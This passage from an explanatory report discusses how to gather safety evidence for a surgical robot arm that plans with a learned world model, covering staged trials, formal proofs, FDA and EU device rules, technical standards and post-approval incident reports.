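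The other remedy is to make the layers fail for different reasons. Wang and colleagues recommend that the layers use partly independent observations and models, and have separate authority over the machine. *RoboAssist* gives an example, in which a separate supervisor monitors the robot's force and joint movement. In trials where the cameras couldn't see the danger, the robot responded protectively 40% of the time without the supervisor and 100% of the time with it. There were only five such trials, so the supervisor could still fail up to 45% of the time.

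The force check responded in about 0.02 seconds and the camera-based check in 4.8 seconds, though different events triggered them. An arm moving at 0.1 metres per second would travel 2 millimetres before the force check responded and 48 centimetres before the camera-based check did, so the camera-based check could hardly protect against the arm pressing on a hand.

Even a hardware circuit isn't fully independent of the rest of the arm. Spilled saline could damage the circuit and a camera cable at once. The manufacturer would have to look for such shared causes before multiplying any rates.

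### Testing where failure is likely

Most handovers in ordinary trials are easy. If 2% of handovers involve a wet clamp, engineers would need 150,000 ordinary handovers to see 3,000 wet clamps, but they could instead wet 3,000 clamps deliberately. If the arm dropped none of them, the upper limit on its drop rate with wet clamps would be 1 in 1,000. Wet clamps would then add at most 2% × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 50,000, to the overall drop rate.

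Imrie and colleagues show how this kind of testing can reveal a problem that random tests miss. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in danger zones. It passed the developers' 1,000 random tests. A verification team then ran another 500 random tests, plus 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

| | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
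|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in danger zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle, so the team recommended going back to the data stage. The small drop in successful missions could be due to chance, but the extra time in danger zones is a clear warning.

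The example also shows how easily a team can accept weak evidence. In the developers' tests, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the tests don't establish a rate of at least 60%. The requirement on danger zones was also meant to apply to every mission, but the tests measured an average, which could be acceptable even if some missions lasted far too long.

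The wet-clamp calculation for the arm depends on the 2% figure being right, and it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test. A world model can suggest more conditions to test, as Google DeepMind's Veo simulator did with the scissors in the laptop. Paired trials can correct the average of many simulated scores, but they rarely include the rarest harms. Targeted tests are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none remain.

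### Proving safety against a model

A proof can cover every case at once. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets that definition within the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

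The arm's force limit is a simple example. The model is the spring equation for the padded gripper, and the safety statement is that the force on a hand never exceeds 20 newtons. The proof covers every position of a still hand, so engineers can replace tens of thousands of handovers with tests of the padding, the motors and the circuits. The proof doesn't cover a hand that moves towards the arm.

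Drops are much harder to cover, because a proof would need a model of how blood affects the grip and how a nurse pulls on a clamp. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody has good enough models of complicated physical systems. Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its range of possibilities includes the true one. This works when the range is narrow. But if the nurse's hand might move anywhere within half a second, the arm may be provably safe only if it stays out of reach.

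The safety statement can also be wrong. Imrie and colleagues' verification team used the results of 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle, with a probability for each change of state. Software then calculated from this model that the vehicle would reach the goal 60.4% of the time and hit the obstacle 5.8% of the time. But the published formulas swap the codes for these two outcomes, so taken literally, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that this is only a misprint, but software would not detect such an error, because it checks whatever formula it is given.

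Model size is another obstacle to proof. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. The predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC has about 300 million parameters. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded a programme led by Dalrymple to develop better tools. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

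The manufacturer of a surgical arm could prove that a small, separate controller always keeps the arm within its speed and force limits, and use trials to assess the harms that those limits don't prevent. This wouldn't require a proof about the arm's whole world model, and it seems the most promising use of proof for now.

### From a practice room to an operating room

Some evidence can come only from real operations, so the manufacturer has to increase the arm's exposure to people gradually:

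| Stage | What the arm does | What the stage can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice room with a dummy patient | Hands instruments to staff | Drops and excessive force in thousands of handovers | How staff behave in a real operation |
| Shadow mode | Plans movements during real operations but doesn't make them | Whether its predictions hold with real staff and wet instruments | How staff would respond to the arm |
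| Supervised use | Hands over instruments while someone stands ready to stop it | How often it fails or needs help | How often it would cause harm without a supervisor |
| Narrow autonomy | Works without a dedicated supervisor, with named instruments in named operations | The failure rate in that use | The rate with other instruments or in other hospitals |

The 3/n rule can help set the size of each step. After 3,000 clean handovers in the practice room, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the hospital then allows 300 supervised handovers, it should expect at most 0.3 failures, provided conditions in the practice room were realistic. Shadow mode can help check whether they were.

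Supervision makes the results harder to interpret because a supervisor's interventions may have prevented injuries. Suppose a supervisor stops the arm 20 times in 10,000 handovers and nobody is hurt. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,300 by the 3/n rule if the manufacturer counts none of the stops as failures, and about 1 in 340 if it counts all 20. The manufacturer could replay the stops in a simulator to estimate how many prevented an injury, but the result would again depend on the simulator.

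Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, propose a similar progression for humanoids. Before a robot enters a working operating room, it would have to pass three tests:

- In a laboratory, it shows that it can perceive, grasp and hand over objects.
- It shows that these skills carry over to new settings, such as simulations, homes or care facilities.
- In a realistic operating room without a patient, it works under human oversight. Testers score whether it understood an instruction separately from whether it carried the instruction out.

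The robot would then begin with low-risk work such as cleaning and preparing rooms between operations. It would move on to the work of circulating and scrub nurses, including handing over instruments, only after meeting safety thresholds set in advance. Kernbach and colleagues exclude high-risk surgical work until the robot has passed every earlier stage. They also require ways for people to take over and for the robot to return to a safe state.

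This order makes sense for learning whether a humanoid falls over, blocks people or gets its feet caught in cables. Kernbach and colleagues note that loss of balance is still common and that wheeled robots may suit early use better. But cleaning a thousand rooms provides little evidence about how a robot handles a scalpel near someone's fingers, so the handover arm would still need its own trials. Homes may not be a lower-stakes place to gather evidence either, because a falling humanoid could badly injure a frail person.

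The proposal doesn't give numbers for its safety thresholds, and the results it cites fall far short of what the arm would need. In one, from outside hospitals, robots' success rate at placing objects rose from 32% to 71%. Kernbach and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful studies showing that humanoids are safe in surgery are still lacking. Among recent handover robots, *RoboNurse-VLA* (2024) left obstacle avoidance and real-world trials to future work, and *RoboAssist* worked in a simulated surgical setting.

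### When to withdraw the claim

The manufacturer should decide before the first operation which events would make it withdraw the claim, because it will be tempted to explain them away afterwards. If the true rate of hard pushes is 1 in 10,000, the chance of four or more in 10,000 handovers is only about 2%, so four would be a reasonable point to withdraw the claim. If the true rate of cuts is 1 in 100,000, the chance of even one in the first 5,000 handovers is about 5%, so a single cut in that period should be enough to withdraw it.

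Other events should suspend the claim before anyone is hurt. Examples include a new type of glove, a replacement camera, or a steadily growing gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. The error log from AMLAS's last stage would help here. For a policy that acts over many steps, Imrie and colleagues advise recording the whole sequence of states, because the mistake may come well before the failure.

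Wang and colleagues recommend repeating a fixed set of tests after an update, then running the new version in shadow mode or on a small scale before giving it full control. If problems appear, the team can stop the learning, return to the previous version, restrict the conditions of use or call for a human review. They found little direct evidence on how well such safeguards keep working over repeated updates.

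## What medical-device and robot-safety rules require

American and European regulators have not written rules specifically for machines that plan with a learned world model. The maker of a robot arm that hands instruments to a nurse would have to work from general device law, guidance on simulations and guidance on AI software, each of which only partly applies to a world model.

### How the FDA would classify the machine

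The FDA classifies a device by its intended use and its risk. Slides from the FDA describe Class I as low risk, Class II as moderate and Class III as high. A maker can reach the market by three main routes:

- In a 510(k) application, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate.
- A De Novo application is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new class that later devices can join through a 510(k).
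- Premarket approval is for Class III and usually requires clinical trials.

Manufacturers often get FDA clearance for surgical robots through a 510(k). The FDA's *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026), a clearance letter, places those instruments in Class II under "Endoscope and accessories". Medtronic (2026) used the same route in November to extend its Hugo robot from urology to general surgery. Even a robot that moves by itself can be cleared this way. Moon Surgical's Maestro, an example in the FDA's slides, tracks instruments in the video and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in view.

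A robot arm can cut someone if it plans a handover badly, while placing a camera badly mostly wastes time. If the arm's planning raised new kinds of safety questions, the FDA could not accept a 510(k), and the maker would need another route. McGuire reports in *Virtuoso Surgical nabs FDA authorization for robotic bladder lesions system* that the FDA used De Novo in November 2026 to create a class for robotic instruments that pass through an endoscope.

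The FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary, the draft covers robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots, remotely operated robots and interventional catheters, so it would not cover a self-steering catheter that uses TD-MPC2, which is both autonomous and an interventional catheter. The FDA says some of the advice may be relevant to autonomous systems, and it scheduled a workshop on them for 2–3 December. ARPA-H, another American health agency, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years to develop autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes.

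The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing its guidance on surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to address questions about animal testing and how to evaluate simulations (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

### When a simulation counts as evidence

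The FDA already accepts some simulation results, as it did with the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. Its current guidance is *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The 2021 draft of that guidance drew heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, according to Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022).

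The idea behind V&V 40 is that a model needs stronger evidence when more depends on it. The maker states the question that the model will help to answer, then considers how much the answer relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer could do. For the handover arm, this might give:

| Use of the simulator | Reliance on the simulator | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
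| Choose which policies to try in a practice room | Moderate, because real trials follow | Wasted time | Roughly correct ranking in a few paired trials |
| Set the speed limit, alongside tests of the padding | Moderate | Bruised hand | Predicted forces that match measurements at several speeds |
| Replace 300,000 real handovers in a claim about cuts | Very high | Cut hand and possible infection | Close agreement on how often cuts happen, including rare causes |

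The same reasoning could apply to a world model, but the FDA wrote its guidance for models based on physics or known mechanisms. The guidance does not cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A maker can still submit results from a learned simulator but can't use this guidance to determine what would make them credible.

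The exclusion makes sense because the method's first check assumes written equations, which a learned model doesn't have. Engineers check that the software solves the equations correctly, then that the results match reality, and finally that the comparison is relevant to the intended use. Paired trials can serve for the second check. The third is the hardest, because a small change such as blue gloves may make the earlier comparison irrelevant. After retraining, the maker would also have to repeat at least some of the paired trials, since the old ones tested a different model.

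### Guidance on AI software

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is closer to what the maker needs, but it is still a draft. Finishing it is another of the priorities for fiscal 2027. It recommends what to include in an application and how to manage risk throughout a device's life. The maker would describe the training data, test the software on separate data, report how well the software works for different groups of patients, and give a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

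This advice is easiest to apply to a network that gives one answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. For a planning robot, the maker would also need evidence about how errors grow over a rollout and how often the planner chooses an action because the model's predictions for it are too favourable.

The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its August discussion paper covers devices where generative methods are integral to the output or function, according to National Law Review's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That scope might include a robot that plans by generating video but exclude one that predicts only latent states, even though both could injure a nurse in the same way.

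The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices sets no requirements, but its ideas would be useful for either robot. It rates risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It also suggests evaluating devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate doctors, by testing knowledge and skills without trying every possible case. This approach is less convincing for a world model. An examiner can assume that a surgeon who operates well under white lights will also manage under yellow ones, but in simulation, changing the background colour made a model fail most of its attempts.

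### Planned updates and models that keep learning

The FDA's main answer to changing software is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future updates in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. The current version of the advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan, which for the handover arm might contain:

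- A description of the changes: each month, the maker retrains the dynamics network on new handovers of the same 12 instruments.
- A protocol for making them: the maker specifies how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the scores the new version must reach.
- An assessment of their impact: the new version may be better with forceps but worse with scalpels, so the maker tests each instrument separately.

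If the maker wanted to add a thirteenth instrument, it would need to ask the FDA again, unless the plan already covered it.

This arrangement suits a model that the maker retrains in its own laboratory. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the maker. Without a plan, an arm updated monthly would be about three versions behind by the time the FDA approved a change. With a plan, the maker can skip the application but still has to test each update. It can't run 30,000 new handovers every month, so it has to convince the FDA that a smaller set of tests would reveal any new danger.

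A model that adapts during use is harder to approve. AdaJEPA changes its weights after each action, and no one can run the protocol's tests on the changed model before the next action. But the FDA's guidance allows plans to include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The maker would then have to test the rule that produces the updates, which is easier if the model resets after each episode, as AdaJEPA does.

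The FDA cleared CamAPS FX for insulin delivery in 2024, even though it adapts to its wearer, because the agency had reviewed this adaptation as part of the design. But CamAPS FX adjusts only a few settings that doctors can check, so its clearance is a weak precedent for a neural network that changes its own weights.

### European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four main classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. For classes IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Closed-loop insulin systems are in class III, the highest, because they measure the patient's condition and decide the treatment. The notified body must approve any change that could affect the safety of a class III device. In the United States, the FDA put the type of glucose controller that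 includes Control-IQ in Class II in 2019.

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The maker must then also manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no maximum failure rate or prediction error.

An amending law called the Omnibus postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the law took effect in July 2026 and set two new dates. The duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own safety laws, and on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Act generally exempts systems sold before the relevant date until their design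 changes significantly, which gives makers an incentive to put off improvements.

The Act has a rule much like the American one for AI that keeps learning after sale. A change that the maker described in its original assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it needs no new assessment under the Act. The maker must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next.

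In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to the device rules. This would spare makers some overlapping paperwork, but patients' protection would depend on how soon the Commission wrote those requirements and how strict they were. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree to the proposal.

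If the handover arm counted as workplace machinery instead of a medical device, the Machinery Regulation would apply from January 2027. It requires an outside assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. The requirement could cover a safety filter that keeps learning, but not the circuits that cap the arm's force and speed.

### What the technical standards cover

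Makers often use technical standards to show that they meet the law. These are the main ones for the machines discussed here:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Finding, judging and reducing the risks of a medical device, and monitoring them after sale |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining medical software, with stricter steps where a failure could do more harm |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and essential performance of robotic surgical equipment |
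| IEC 80601-2-78 | The same for robots used in rehabilitation, including medical exoskeletons |
| ISO 13482 | Robots that assist people outside medicine, including wearable ones |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and the workplaces where they operate, including contact with people |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing has broken but the system's abilities are inadequate |

None of these rules specifies how large a world model's prediction error may be, how to show that its learned dynamics hold in a new hospital, or how much retraining invalidates earlier test results. ISO 21448, a standard for cars, comes closest because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and a world model can make a dangerous prediction even when all its software and hardware work as designed.

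The standards are still useful for the rest of the machine. IEC 62304 lets a maker count protections outside the software when deciding how strict the software's development process must be. If a circuit reliably limits a robot arm's force, the software that plans the arm's path may need a less strict process for that hazard.

### Reports and recalls after approval

In the United States, a maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. In the EU, the usual limit for a serious incident is 15 days, or 10 for a death. The FDA can count a software update that corrects a dangerous fault as a recall, even if the hospital keeps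 the device.

These systems may not show whether a world model was the cause. A nurse can report that the arm pressed on her hand, but investigators also need to know which version of the model was running, what force it predicted and what the sensors recorded. If the model was adapting, that version may no longer exist unless the arm saved a copy.

Reports to the FDA can prove little, as a case from sinus surgery illustrates. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, TruDi's distributor, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points. In the roughly three years before the announcement, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury.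 Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured by November 2025.

Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it did not design or manufacture TruDi. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

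Reports averaged fewer than three a year before the change and about 25 a year afterwards, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation didn't change. Several reports can concern the same incident, and lawsuits may prompt more people to file reports. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but we can't tell whether AI made TruDi more dangerous without the number of operations and the details of each case.

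Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In 16 reports, people claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, with no harm to patients. Another report included a claim that an ultrasound program had mislabelled parts of a fetus. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes the program, said the report didn't indicate a safety issue.

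The recall figures are stronger evidence of a general problem. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. According to their review, that was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The higher rate doesn't establish that AI caused the faults, since a recall can concern a battery or a label. Paone (2026) complained in *ICYMI* that the Reuters report would spread negative perceptions of AI.

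### Too slow or too weak?

Some critics think the rules can't keep up with AI. SAGES (2025), a society of surgeons, argues that regulators designed the device classes for products with fixed functions. If a maker finds that its robot arm handles wet clamps poorly, a long review of the fix leaves nurses working with the old version.

Others think the rules are too lax. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. Most of these devices don't have to be tested on patients, and makers can cite predicate devices that had no AI. According to current and former staff, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main review units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency applies the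 same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

The complaint about speed is weaker for routine retraining, because a maker with a change control plan already doesn't have to apply again for each planned update. Most of the remaining delay comes from testing, which a faster review wouldn't shorten. Everhart's criticism is strongest when a maker adds AI to an existing device and uses the old version as its predicate. It applies less to a robot that operates by itself, because the FDA can reject the comparison and require a trial. But the agency hasn't yet explained what such a trial should show.

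Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA, in its discussion paper, considers accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For the handover arm, this could mean learning the true rate of cuts only after nurses are injured. If the arm cut someone once in 1,000 handovers instead of once in 100,000, a hospital with 10,000 handovers a year would expect ten cuts in the first year. Monitoring could limit the harm if the hospital stopped using the arm after the first cut or two, but the maker would also need to know how many handovers had taken place and to have kept the model's predictions from each injury.
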